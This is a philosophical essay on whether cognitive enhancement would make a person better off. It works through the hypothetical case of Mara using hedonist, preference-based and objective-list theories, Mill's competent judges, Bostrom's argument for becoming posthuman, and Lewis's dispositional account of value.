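# Cognitive enhancement and what people count as happiness

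## What the question asks

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that improves a healthy person's memory, reasoning, attention or ability to appreciate things. Schooling counts, and so would a brain implant. Enhancement bears on the old ethical problem of what makes a life go well for the person living it, because someone who thinks and perceives differently may also come to enjoy and want different things. Her life might then be better by her earlier standards, or it might only seem better to her because her standards have changed.

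Suppose Mara is healthy and spends most evenings talking about football with old friends. An AI offers her a programme that would improve her memory, her reasoning and how much she can hear in a piece of music. She has never composed anything, but after the programme she would probably prefer composing to talking about football, and the AI tells her so in advance. The programme is safe and works as described, and nobody is pressing her to accept. She still has to decide whether the result would be an improvement.

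Since Mara isn't ill, the programme isn't therapy. Writers on the subject usually contrast enhancement with therapy, which repairs disease or injury, but Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, give several reasons to distrust the distinction. If a neurological disease lowered a gifted woman's cognitive capacity by one standard deviation but left her above average, curing her would be therapy. Adding one standard deviation to the capacity of a healthy man who starts two below the average would be enhancement, even though he would end up with less capacity than she had while ill. Bostrom and Roache find it hard to see why the labels should matter ethically here. They also point out that office workers already enhance themselves with coffee, and that glasses and a personal assistant would count as enhancements too unless an enhancement must be in some sense internal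 to the person.

How far the programme goes matters more for Mara. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls an enhancement moderate if it improves an ability to a level within or close to what human beings can now reach, and radical if the new level greatly exceeds that. A moderate version of the programme might let Mara hear music as a conservatoire student hears it. A radical version would let her hear it as no human being ever has. The reviewer objects that the benchmark changes over time, since by the standards of the late eighteenth century computers have already enhanced human intellect radically. Agar grants that the border is vague. But the two versions differ enough that an argument about the moderately enhanced Mara may fail for the radically enhanced one. Agar associates radical enhancement with transformative change, a change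 in a person that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements.

### Four things that could change

Suppose Mara accepts, and a year later her friends remark that her idea of happiness has changed. They could mean several things.

They could mean that different things now give Mara pleasure. Arguments about the offside rule, which used to fill an evening, now bore her, and a change of key that she would once have missed delights her. It is unclear whether this is a change of values. Somebody who learns to like olives has not revised her view of the good life. If Mara cared all along about enjoying her evenings, she still does, and only looks for that enjoyment elsewhere. If she cared about the football and the friends for their own sake, losing the pleasure may mean she is starting to care about them less.

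Or they could mean that she uses the word differently. Even without enhancement, people use "happiness" in several senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, people ordinarily use it for a short-lived state, often a feeling of contentment, while philosophers more often apply it to a whole life. One can therefore call a life happy even if the person was miserable for most of it, though this is unusual and may cause confusion. Psychologists who study happiness usually mean contentment or satisfaction with life as people themselves report it. Suppose Mara used to say "I'm happy" about a good Thursday, but after the programme she keeps the word for a life that has produced something. Her questionnaire scores would drop even if only her vocabulary had changed. "Well-being" is the safer term for how well a life goes for the person living it.

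Mara might also come to give pleasure less weight, or more, against other goods. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) retells a story about Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Freud still found torment unpleasant, but he ranked clear thought above pleasure. Mara could likewise enjoy everything she enjoys now and still choose a bad-tempered evening with a half-finished trio, because the trio has come to matter more to her. This looks most like a change of values, although someone could still reply that she always ranked achievement high and never had much of it within reach.

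Finally, Mara might get better at getting what she already wants. With a stronger memory, she recalls the old line-ups her friends argue about, follows the tactical points and stops forgetting birthdays, and the football evenings improve. This is the only one of the four changes that clearly leaves her values as they were. Bostrom and Roache describe transhumanists, their name for advocates of enhancement, as seeking states and attributes that individuals may desire in order to improve their lives, and that description easily fits this change. The problem is that Mara's programme would probably bring about all four changes at once.

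### Three theories of well-being

Whether the programme would be good for Mara depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, as Parfit did.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person who lives it. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure's worth depends on its duration and intensity, so a hedonist of his kind judges the programme by adding up the pleasure and subtracting the pain. Suppose a football evening gives Mara three hours of pleasure at an intensity of 6, for a total of 18, while a composing evening gives her two hours at 8 and one hour of frustration at minus 2, for a total of 14. On these invented figures, the programme would make her worse off, even though the enhanced Mara would rather compose. Other figures could reverse the result. Her later preference is at most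 evidence about the totals, unless one follows John Stuart Mill, who added quality to duration and intensity and let people who knew both pleasures decide which was better.

A preference-based theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want under stated conditions. Part of its appeal comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user whatever experiences she most values for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Preference theorists can explain why, because a person who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, and on the machine she would only seem to. On this theory, whether the programme would be good for Mara depends on which wants count. If only her present wants count, and she doesn't want to compose, the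 programme has little to offer her except better football evenings, and it would probably end those evenings.

However, present wants can be a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and may now stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, so his choice is weak evidence that the monastery is best for him. Cases like his lead preference theorists to consider what a person would want if she were fully informed. Mara seems to be in much the same position with composing as the monk is with gardening. But the monk could try gardening for a week and remain the same person, whereas Mara cannot hear what the enhanced Mara hears unless she takes the programme, which may change her wants as it informs them.

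An objective-list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Under the programme, Mara would gain in ability, rational activity and awareness of beauty, but she would give up evenings with old friends, and there is a strong case for including friendship on the list. The verdict then depends on how much each item weighs, which the list alone does not specify. Critics also call such theories élitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Parfit mentions a composite view that weakens this objection. On that view, what is good for someone is to have knowledge, beauty, love and the rest while strongly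 wanting them, and having them or wanting them alone has little or no value. Harmony lessons would therefore do the present Mara little good if they bored her, but they would benefit her once she came to want what they offer.

A preference theorist and a list theorist might both advise Mara to compose, but for different reasons. Parfit's example is deception. On a preference-based theory, being deceived is bad for a person because she wants not to be deceived, whereas a list theorist holds that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. This difference matters a great deal once an AI can change what someone wants, though it can seem unimportant while her wants are stable. If things are good for Mara because she wants them, then new things become good for her when her wants change, but if she ought to want things because they are good for her, then her new wants may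 be mistaken or may be discoveries of what is good for her.

### What pleasure is

A hedonist might hope to avoid this dispute by arguing that pleasure is the same thing before and after the programme. Whether that is true depends on what pleasure is. In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Bramble divides the main accounts of pleasure into two groups.

According to felt-quality accounts, an experience is a pleasure purely because of how it feels. In the classic version, all pleasures share a single distinctive feeling. Other philosophers compare pleasantness to colour, which red and blue have in common although nothing about red is bluish, or to volume, a dimension along which all sounds vary. On any of these versions, enhancement gives Mara new sources of pleasure without changing what pleasure is. When Bramble wishes that he could enjoy asparagus, or a musician his friends admire, he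 wants the experience his friends are having, not a new attitude to the taste or sound he gets now. Similarly, a fugue that Mara now hears as clutter might sound to her after enhancement like separate voices answering one another, and this new experience would have a pleasantness that the old one lacked. A hedonist could then, in principle, put the football evenings and the composing evenings on one scale, whatever Mara thought of either.

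According to attitude-based accounts, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it takes a favourable attitude to it. On an early version, that attitude was wanting the experience to continue, but a passer-by can enjoy the scent of a garden without any wish to linger. Bramble considers Chris Heathwood's version the most plausible. On that version, a pleasure is an experience that a person, while having it, wants to be having for its own sake. Parfit describes a similar view, which he calls preference-hedonism, and adds that a pleasure is greater the more the person wants it.

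Mara's attitude to a football evening could change while everything else about it, including the jokes, voices and sensations, stays the same. If she wanted that experience for its own sake before the programme but not afterwards, then on an attitude-based account the evening has stopped being a pleasure. Pleasure still means an experience wanted for its own sake, but different experiences now fit that description because her attitude has changed.

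In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that the most plausible form of hedonism and the most plausible form of the desire theory are the same, because pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. If he is right, a hedonist can't avoid the difficulty about changing wants by talking about pleasure instead. The 6 and the 8 in the sum above would measure how much Mara wanted each experience while she was having it, and the programme acts on those wants. But only wants directed at the experience count. If the enhanced Mara composes because she wants there to be a finished trio, and dislikes the hours it takes, her preference for composing does not make those hours pleasant.

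The long-standing objection to felt-quality accounts is that pleasures are too varied to share a single feeling. Parfit compares the pleasures of quenching a fierce thirst, hearing music, solving an intellectual puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy, and he finds no distinctive quality common to them all. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, had looked for a constant feeling in his own pleasures and found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) includes the reply that introspection is fallible and that inspecting a feeling may dim it, so a failed search is not decisive.

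Bramble objects that attitude-based accounts get the explanation backwards, since people want an experience because it is pleasant. He adds that people have pleasures they are unaware of, and cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell and only then realized how much it had added to his experience of people, books, the city and the spring. Some of what Mara gets from her football evenings may be like that, and she would not think to mention it if the AI asked her what she stood to lose. Parfit describes a case that supports attitude-based accounts. People who take certain drugs say that their sensations have not changed but that they no longer dislike them, and everyone would call those drugs effective painkillers. This suggests that a pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it. But the case concerns pain rather than pleasure, and it relies on the same kind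 of introspective report that defenders of felt quality distrust, so the matter remains open.

### Reflective equilibrium and the three positions

Besides her likes and wants, Mara has opinions about which evenings are worth having, and she may think hard about them before and after the programme. Philosophers call the end point of such thinking reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in *The New Riddle of Induction*. People amend a rule that yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference that violates a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman conceded that this looks circular, but held that rules and inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

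John Rawls proposed the method for ethics. He began from considered judgements, the ones a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a narrow equilibrium only makes her initial judgements more coherent. She reaches a wide equilibrium after weighing rival principles and the arguments for them, which can overturn many of those judgements. Mara might judge that an evening with old friends is never wasted, and also hold that people ought to use whatever rare abilities they have. The two don't conflict today, because she has no rare ability. After the programme she has one that takes up her evenings, so she has to revise either the judgement or the principle.

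There are three positions on what enhancement does to a person like Mara. The first is that it makes people better judges of pleasure, so the enhanced Mara's preference for composing is good evidence that composing is the better pleasure. The second is that it reveals values people already hold, so the enhanced Mara wants what the present Mara would want if she could see and hear more. The third is that it replaces people's values, so the enhanced Mara approves of her new life by standards the present Mara does not hold.

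## The case that smarter people are better judges of pleasure

The argument for trusting the enhanced Mara's preference goes back to Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Critics had called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine because it gives life no higher aim than pleasure. Utilitarians before Mill usually replied that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and carry less risk than bodily ones. Mill agreed but thought they could have gone further, because some kinds of pleasure are worth more than others simply as pleasures.

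### Who counts as a competent judge

Mill argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, because people consider quality when they value anything else and it would be absurd to value pleasures by amount alone. He judges the quality of two pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is the more desirable pleasure. If they would also keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, he considers its quality so superior that quantity hardly matters.

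Mill then makes a factual claim that people who know both kinds of pleasure equally well, and are equally able to enjoy both, strongly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. His evidence is that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that fools are more satisfied with their lives. He concludes that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. A fool may disagree, but Mill thinks the fool knows only his own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

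A competent judge of two pleasures must know both and still be able to appreciate both. Where competent judges disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict as final. He defends settling a question of value by vote on the grounds that nobody has a better method even for quantity, since the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both.

Some people who have known the higher pleasures still turn to the lower ones. Mill puts part of this down to weakness, since people also ruin their health for indulgences they know aren't worth it. Others start out with noble enthusiasms and become indolent as they get older. Mill believes that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower. He calls that capacity "a very tender plant", which dies in most young people if their work and company don't exercise it. People who have lost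 it can no longer enjoy both kinds of pleasure, so their choice does not count. This reply is fair only if we can check that they have lost the capacity without relying on what they chose, because otherwise Mill could disqualify any judge who disagreed with him.

Under Mill's rule, only someone who knows both pleasures can say which is better. The present Mara knows football evenings but not composing, so she can't compare them. She also can't settle the matter by calling one of them higher, because Mill counts the pleasures of feeling, imagination and moral sentiment as higher along with those of the intellect, and a football evening spent arguing with old friends involves most of these.

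Enhancement could produce someone who has known both kinds of pleasure, as Mill's rule requires. That person would be a better judge than Socrates, who knew the pleasures of food and drink but had never lived as a fool. Mara, for example, spent years unable to follow a fugue. Radical enhancement raises a different problem because it offers pleasures that no human being has ever had. Today's best judges of music would be no more able to judge the new music than the fool is to judge philosophy, so Mill's rule could not be applied until somebody had undergone the enhancement.

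### From gifted people to posthumans

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (health, emotion or cognition) far above what any human can now reach without new technology. Cognition here includes the ability to appreciate music and humour as well as memory and reasoning. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He does not claim that every posthuman life would be good, and he leaves cost, risk and social effects aside.

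Bostrom starts with a story of gradual improvement, told in the second person. At first you concentrate better, remember names and hear layers of structure in music that you used to miss. Gossip magazines still amuse you, though differently, and you get more out of Proust. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football, you find new friends who discuss things that now seem more significant, and together you campaign for political prisoners. Bostrom says your life has improved by any reasonable criteria, and you are still within the human range. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and share thoughts that no unenhanced person could have.

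The story makes the prospect vivid, but Bostrom builds a good deal into it. He stipulates that the enhanced person enjoys nearly everything, grows more affectionate and takes up good causes. The old friends in the pub might also have their own view of whether her life has improved by any reasonable criteria. His argument for the value of greater cognition is separate from the story, and it runs roughly as follows:

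1. People who already have a high capacity want more of it at least as much as people who have less.
2. People with a high capacity are generally better judges of what it is worth, and of what a further increase would be worth.
3. So further increases are probably worth having for their own sake, at least within the present human range.
4. It would be implausible for increases to be worth having right up to the human limit and worth nothing beyond it.
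5. So increases beyond the limit are probably worth having too.

Bostrom describes his evidence that gifted people want further gains as anecdotal. He notes that musically gifted people tend to work harder at their music than people without an ear for it. Because this may be partly due to the greater money and esteem they get for each improvement, he imagines a group in solitary confinement for life, supplied with books, instruments and paints. He expects that the most talented at the start would still work at least as hard as the others to develop their talent. On his account, greater ability does not reduce the value of further gains in the way that wealth reduces the value of an extra hundred dollars.

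He also points out that the gifted may be a biased sample. If people become good at music only by working hard at it, then those who are good at it wanted to be good from the start. Their wish for more ability would reflect that earlier desire rather than better knowledge of what musical ability is worth. Enhancement could in principle avoid this problem, because an AI could give musical ability to people who had never cared for music. If they then wanted more, an earlier desire could not explain why. But people who volunteer for such a programme probably want the ability already, so even Mara's later enthusiasm might have to be discounted a little.

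Bostrom calls the whole argument defeasible, meaning that further information or better reasoning could overturn it. He accepts that even the best available judges can desire something that isn't desirable. Theories of value like David Lewis's tie what is valuable for a person to what she would value under ideal conditions. Today's best judges don't meet those conditions, because they are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly acquainted with what enhancement would be like.

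Even if gifted people are good judges of pleasure, their judgments may not show that capacities beyond the human range would be valuable. It would be a strange coincidence if extra capacity stopped being valuable exactly at the present human limit, but it could stop at some point beyond it. Height, which the transhumanist writer David Pearce discusses in BLTC Research's *Superhappiness*, is an example. Many people would like to be a bit taller, but hardly anyone wants to be a thousand metres tall. Gifted musicians can say what the next improvement would be worth to them, but their evidence gets weaker the further the improvement is from anything they have experienced.

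### The larger space of possible lives

Bostrom also makes an argument that doesn't rely on judges. He argues that vastly more lives are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones, since posthuman capacities allow for more thoughts, emotions and musical structures, and much longer lives. He thinks only a lack of imagination could lead anyone to suppose that the best lives are all open to humans already. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land is likely to contain great riches.

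If P includes everything in H, the best life in P must be at least as good as the best life in H, since adding options to a set can't make its best member worse. This result is weak for someone in Mara's position, because the typical life in P might still be worse than the typical life in H, and she would have to find a good one where her present judgement is a poor guide. P also may not include everything in H. If enhancement takes away the ability to enjoy certain ordinary lives, the two sets only overlap, and the best life might be one that is no longer available.

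The philosopher Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), objects that something unknown cannot be a reason for anything. A person who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, for example that it is safe and she likes flying. Nobody can give comparable reasons for an experience that humans cannot imagine. Vaccari cites Agar, who compared Bostrom to a home buyer willing to buy sight unseen, and who also imagined posthumans with a keen sense of smell enjoying the scent of dog excrement. Their enjoyment gives parents today no reason to equip their children for that pleasure.

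Vaccari's objection is too strong as a general rule, because people often have good reason to investigate what they don't understand. The tribe in the valley has reason to send scouts but much less reason to move everyone over the ridge at once, and a radical change to one's own mind may be more like moving than scouting. The moderate version of Mara's programme is closer to kite-surfing, because conservatoire students already hear what she would hear and she can ask them about it.

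Vaccari also denies that greater capacities reliably benefit the people who have them. Someone whose parents had made him a mathematical genius might prefer to spend his days drinking beer and watching soap operas, or he might be depressed and ruin the lives of those around him. Vaccari borrows another example, Cynthia, from a book by Allen Buchanan and colleagues. Her empathy would make her a kind social worker, but she uses it to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees. He adds that even if memory is good in itself, more memory is not necessarily better. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection by comparing capacities to money and health, which normally improve a life but sometimes make it worse. Vaccari replies that it is hard to determine what is normal here. That is a serious problem for a plan to transform the species, which is his main target, but it matters less to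 one person deciding whether to be enhanced, since people choose an education on much the same basis.

Vaccari also charges that Bostrom treats the popularity of certain improvements as proof of their value. This fits what Bostrom says about emotion, where he appeals to how eagerly many people seek to feel better. It fits his argument about cognition less well, because there he gives special weight to people who have the capacity in question. The difficulty with that argument is showing that these people are better judges and not just more enthusiastic.

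### Losing one side of the comparison

Mill's judges must be able to enjoy both of the pleasures they compare, and enhancement could remove their ability to enjoy one of them. Bostrom replies to a similar worry, that great works of human culture might lose their appeal for posthumans. He sees no reason why someone who learns to appreciate complex things should stop appreciating simple ones. A person who loves Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs, and an admirer of Cézanne can still enjoy a sunrise. Bostrom adds that if posthumans did lose some simple pleasures, they could make up for it by creating new cultural riches.

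These two replies affect the argument from competent judges differently. A listener who enjoys both Schoenberg and folk song can compare them. If she has lost her love of folk song and gained new pleasures that compensate for it, she may be very well off, but she can no longer say which was the better pleasure. Mill dismissed the middle-aged idlers as judges because they had lost the higher pleasures, and the same reasoning would also disqualify an enhanced person who has lost the simple ones.

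The enhanced Mara, who is now bored by arguments about the offside rule, seems to be in this position. She remembers enjoying them, and her memory is some evidence of how pleasant they were. But an adult who remembers the thrill of spinning round until she fell over is not well placed to say that concerts are more pleasant, only that she now prefers them. Mara could make a better comparison if the programme were reversible and she spent alternate months with and without it. Even then, she would never enjoy both kinds of evening with the same mind, and her verdict might change from month to month.

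Bostrom lists conditions under which a person could become posthuman and still be the same person. Two of these conditions are that she gains new capacities without losing old ones, and that she can still use the old ones from time to time. Meeting these two would also keep her qualified as a judge in Mill's sense. A moderate enhancement programme might well meet them, since many students who train at a conservatoire still like football. It is much harder to know whether a mind far beyond the human range could still enjoy a pub argument as people do now.

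Adaptation is a further complication. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He takes people with paraplegia to be better judges of such lives, and he is surely right. But they are judging whether the life is worth living, not whether it is better than the one they had before. People get used to a great deal, and Mara would probably get used to life after the programme. If she says a year later that she is glad to be alive and busy with her trio, that shows that the result is not a disaster, but not that composing is the better pleasure.

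### Whether the preferred pleasure is the more pleasant one

Even a qualified judge might prefer a pleasure for some reason other than its pleasantness. Mill considers several explanations of why intelligent people refuse to become fools, including pride, love of liberty and love of excitement. He settles on a sense of dignity, which he thinks people have in rough proportion to their higher faculties. But someone who refuses because being a fool would be beneath her has not said that thinking is more pleasant. Mill answers that dignity is so essential to the happiness of people who feel it strongly that they could want something that conflicts with it only for a moment. If so, people with little sense of dignity miss less by living without it. The programme might give Mara a strong reason not to go back that would not have applied to her before she started.

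*Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character* (1992) sets out a dilemma that many readers find in Mill's view. If higher pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure, Mill doesn't need quality, and Bentham's measures of intensity and duration are enough. If they are better for some other reason, something besides pleasure seems to be making them good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. Beaumont's *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* describes the usual interpretation, on which Mill still values a life by adding up its pleasures and pains, but quality now counts towards the value of each. In *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, Saunders defends Mill by comparing pleasure to wine, whose quality and quantity are separate properties that a drinker can trade off against each other. On this view, quality belongs to the pleasure itself, so Mill can remain a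 hedonist.

This may save Mill's theory, but it doesn't show that his judges detect the quality of a pleasure when they state a preference. Freud knew both conditions when he refused painkillers, and it would be odd to infer from his choice that thinking in torment was the higher pleasure.

In Roger Crisp's thought experiment *Haydn and the Oyster*, an angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice of two lives on Earth. As the composer Joseph Haydn, it would write wonderful music, influence the development of the symphony, meet with success and honour, and be cheerful and popular. As an oyster, it would have only mild sensual pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it could live for a very long time. Ask Philosopher's *Mill and higher pleasures* (2016) explains that if pleasure is measured by intensity multiplied by duration, an oyster with a tiny amount of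 pleasure over millions of years has a better life than Haydn had in his 77. If Haydn's life contained 50 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contained a hundredth of a unit, Haydn's total would be 3,850 units, and the oyster would overtake him after 385,000 years.

Most people would still choose Haydn. Mill can explain this with his stricter test, since competent judges would not give up Haydn's pleasures for any amount of the oyster's. Saunders thinks Mill can also answer the case if quality and quantity can be traded off. But the rate of exchange could not be fixed, because a long enough oyster life would then outweigh Haydn's. Extra years of mild pleasure would have to count for less and less. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes a similar position, in which it can be rational to give up some mental pleasure for some bodily pleasure,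 but no amount of bodily pleasure could justify losing the capacity for mental pleasure altogether.

Nobody who chooses Haydn's life over the oyster's is a competent judge, because nobody has been an oyster. The description of Haydn's life also includes fine music, influence and honour, all of which people value for reasons other than the pleasure they bring. The choice may therefore show that people value composing great music, rather than that they think Haydn's life more pleasant. An objective-list theorist could welcome that result and still recommend the programme to Mara, but a hedonist could not use it. Crisp himself remains sympathetic to hedonism, and in *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006) he defends it against the charge that it is a philosophy of swine.

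Bostrom uses Haydn for a different purpose. He imagines a man called Joe Bloggs who agrees, by his own criteria, that Haydn had the better life. Becoming Haydn still might not be good for Bloggs, because he might not survive the change, or might have to break a commitment to Mrs Bloggs that matters more to him than any symphony. So even if we knew which pleasures were best, Mara would still have to consider what her friends mean to her.

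### Raising mood instead of intelligence

If pleasure alone counts, raising intelligence is an indirect way to improve a life. Pearce claims that neither superintelligence nor an unlimited lifespan would make people much happier in the long run unless people also recalibrated the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of mood to return to its usual level after good or bad events. He proposes raising that level directly, with genetic or other biological changes to the brain.

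In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a football evening gave Mara 18 units of pleasure and a composing evening gave her 14. If a change in her brain chemistry made every hour 3 units more pleasant, a three-hour football evening would give her 27 units and a three-hour composing evening 23. She would gain 9 units a night while keeping her friends and without learning any harmony. Football with the change would also give her more pleasure than composing with or without it. A hedonist like Bentham ought to recommend the change ahead of the programme.

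Pearce wants people to live by "gradients of bliss", with some experiences still better than others, so that differences in feeling could still guide behaviour. Boredom, for example, could be less interesting than fascination without being unpleasant. He does not propose permanent, uniform ecstasy, which he calls wireheading (the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres) and considers effective but indiscriminate. He also hopes that people would get their most intense rewards from the activities they consider most worthwhile. Mara could decide which activities those were before anybody adjusted her brain.

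Intelligence might even make matters worse for a hedonist. Pearce mentions a strain of clever laboratory mice, called Doogie mice, which have an extra copy of one type of brain receptor and are chronically more sensitive to pain. One strain of mice is weak evidence about people, but Mill himself accepted that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely. The relationship between intelligence and happiness in humans is an empirical question, as is the strength of the treadmill. Pearce's case against relying on intelligence depends heavily on his assertion that the treadmill would cancel most of the gains from it.

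Mill might answer that better mood brings contentment rather than happiness, a distinction he uses to explain how Socrates can be less satisfied than the fool and still happier. But Pearce predicts experiences far more intense and varied than any available now, which is more than contentment. Bostrom treats better mood and greater cognition as compatible aims. He counts the capacity to enjoy life among the things worth enhancing, cites Pearce on gradients of pleasure, and thinks that greater cognition is worth more to someone who can enjoy it. If Mara could have only one, the better choice under hedonism would still be whichever gave her more pleasure, and that might well be the improvement in mood.

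### What people want besides happiness

Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument against treating pleasure as all that matters. If only pleasant experience mattered, people should plug in, and most say they would not. Pearce replies that raising someone's mood does not cut her off from the world. The happiest people at present tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people are more likely to withdraw, so Mara might see more of her friends if she felt better. This is a good defence of his proposal, but it does not answer the challenge to hedonism. It reassures people who value contact with reality, which a strict hedonist would have no objection to losing.

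People who refuse the experience machine have never been on it, so by Mill's rule they know only one side of the comparison, like his fool. Their refusal therefore can't be good evidence about which life is more pleasant, though it is better evidence that they value something besides experience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, describes a similar refusal in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real discovery could not compete. Yudkowsky answered that this was possible and that he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. He would not value beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw, but he argues that happiness is not the only thing he values just because it accompanies the others. Proving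 that it is would require showing that nothing else ever counts as a reason for what he does.

A hedonist can accept this description of Yudkowsky and still think he would be better off with the pills. People value many things that do not improve their own lives, including the happiness of strangers, and Yudkowsky is describing the future he wants as much as the life that would be best for him. His example does show why Mara might turn down a pill that made football feel exactly like composing. An aspiring novelist would refuse the experience machine for the same reason.

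Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* makes another argument that favours intelligence, although it also begins with a difficulty. It discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has written comic operas, contributed to group theory and studied the brain for decades. Peer has also modified his own mind, and he now happily carves table legs. He has finished 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Part of his worry is that learning uses up fun, because nobody can have the same insight twice. A novice learns several deep ideas from a first Rubik's Cube but far fewer from a second. Smarter people learn faster, so they should run out of fun sooner.

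Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Novelty* that smarter minds also have more fun available to them. Tasks that would bore a person can occupy a chimpanzee for a lifetime, but a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. Fun problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a mind improves, some problems become too easy while others come within reach. In an earlier piece, *Fun Theory*, he suggested that the space of fun grows exponentially with intelligence, though he admitted that he had not demonstrated it. His argument in *Complex Novelty* requires much slower growth. Even if the fun open to a mind of size N grew only as fast as N squared, he thinks there would be more than anyone could use.

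That depends on how fast the mind uses up the fun available to it. If Mara's mind doubled in size on this measure, she would have four times as much fun available. If she also got through it twice as fast, it would last twice as long as before, but if she got through it four times as fast, it would last no longer. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the speed and calls his argument inconclusive. He also counts kinds of fun rather than measuring how much pleasure they give. A chimpanzee with fewer games may enjoy them just as much. Mara seems perfectly happy arguing about the offside rule every week, but extra variety would benefit her if she were running out of things to enjoy, or if she valued novelty and challenge for their own sake.

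## The case that enhancement reveals what a person already values

Suppose the enhanced Mara is no better than anyone else at judging pleasure. Her wish to compose might still matter to the present Mara, who might have the same wish if she could hear what goes on in a fugue. Composing would then have been one of her values all along, and the programme would only have let her discover it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives a simpler case, in which someone has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Sobel thinks that eating some could benefit him even though he doesn't want it, and it would be odd to say that the first mouthful had given him new tastes.

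Mara can't try composing as easily as he can try pineapple, because the programme has to alter her brain before she can hear what she is missing. Before asking how much that matters, we need to explain how someone can hold a value she neither acts on nor recognizes.

### Values as dispositions

The philosopher David Lewis gave such an account in his 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted as Lewis, 1999). His rough idea is that values are what we are disposed to value. More exactly, a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A glass sitting safely on a shelf is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Likewise, Mara could be disposed to value composing even if she didn't think about it for years.

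The definition is incomplete until someone specifies what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) sets out Lewis's answers. To value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning they can accurately imagine what it would be like. "We" may be a large group who share the relevant dispositions or, at the smallest, only the speaker.

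A desire to desire something is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Smokers who wish they didn't crave cigarettes have a desire without the matching meta-preference. Mara could end up in the same position if the programme left her unable to keep away from the piano, but she wished she still looked forward to evenings with her friends. She would then desire composing without valuing it. Lewis's test is therefore stricter than Mill's, which went by what competent judges prefer, whether or not they were glad to prefer it.

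Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is therefore true. Mara can be wrong about her values because she can be wrong about what she would want to want in conditions she has never been in. If her present opinion settled what she values, she could hardly discover a value.

It is less clear that Lewis has captured what people ordinarily mean by value. He argued that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why, since no such possibility exists. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that we ignore it. Someone can care a lot about having a spotless kitchen and still doubt that spotlessness has much value. Lewis could answer that this person wants a spotless kitchen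 without wanting to want one, but some people are content to be fussy and still think spotlessness doesn't matter much. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not defended his theory successfully as an analysis of the ordinary concept, though one could still defend it as a proposal to reform that concept. On that reading, "Mara already valued composing" is a useful new way to describe her, but not what her friends would have meant by those words.

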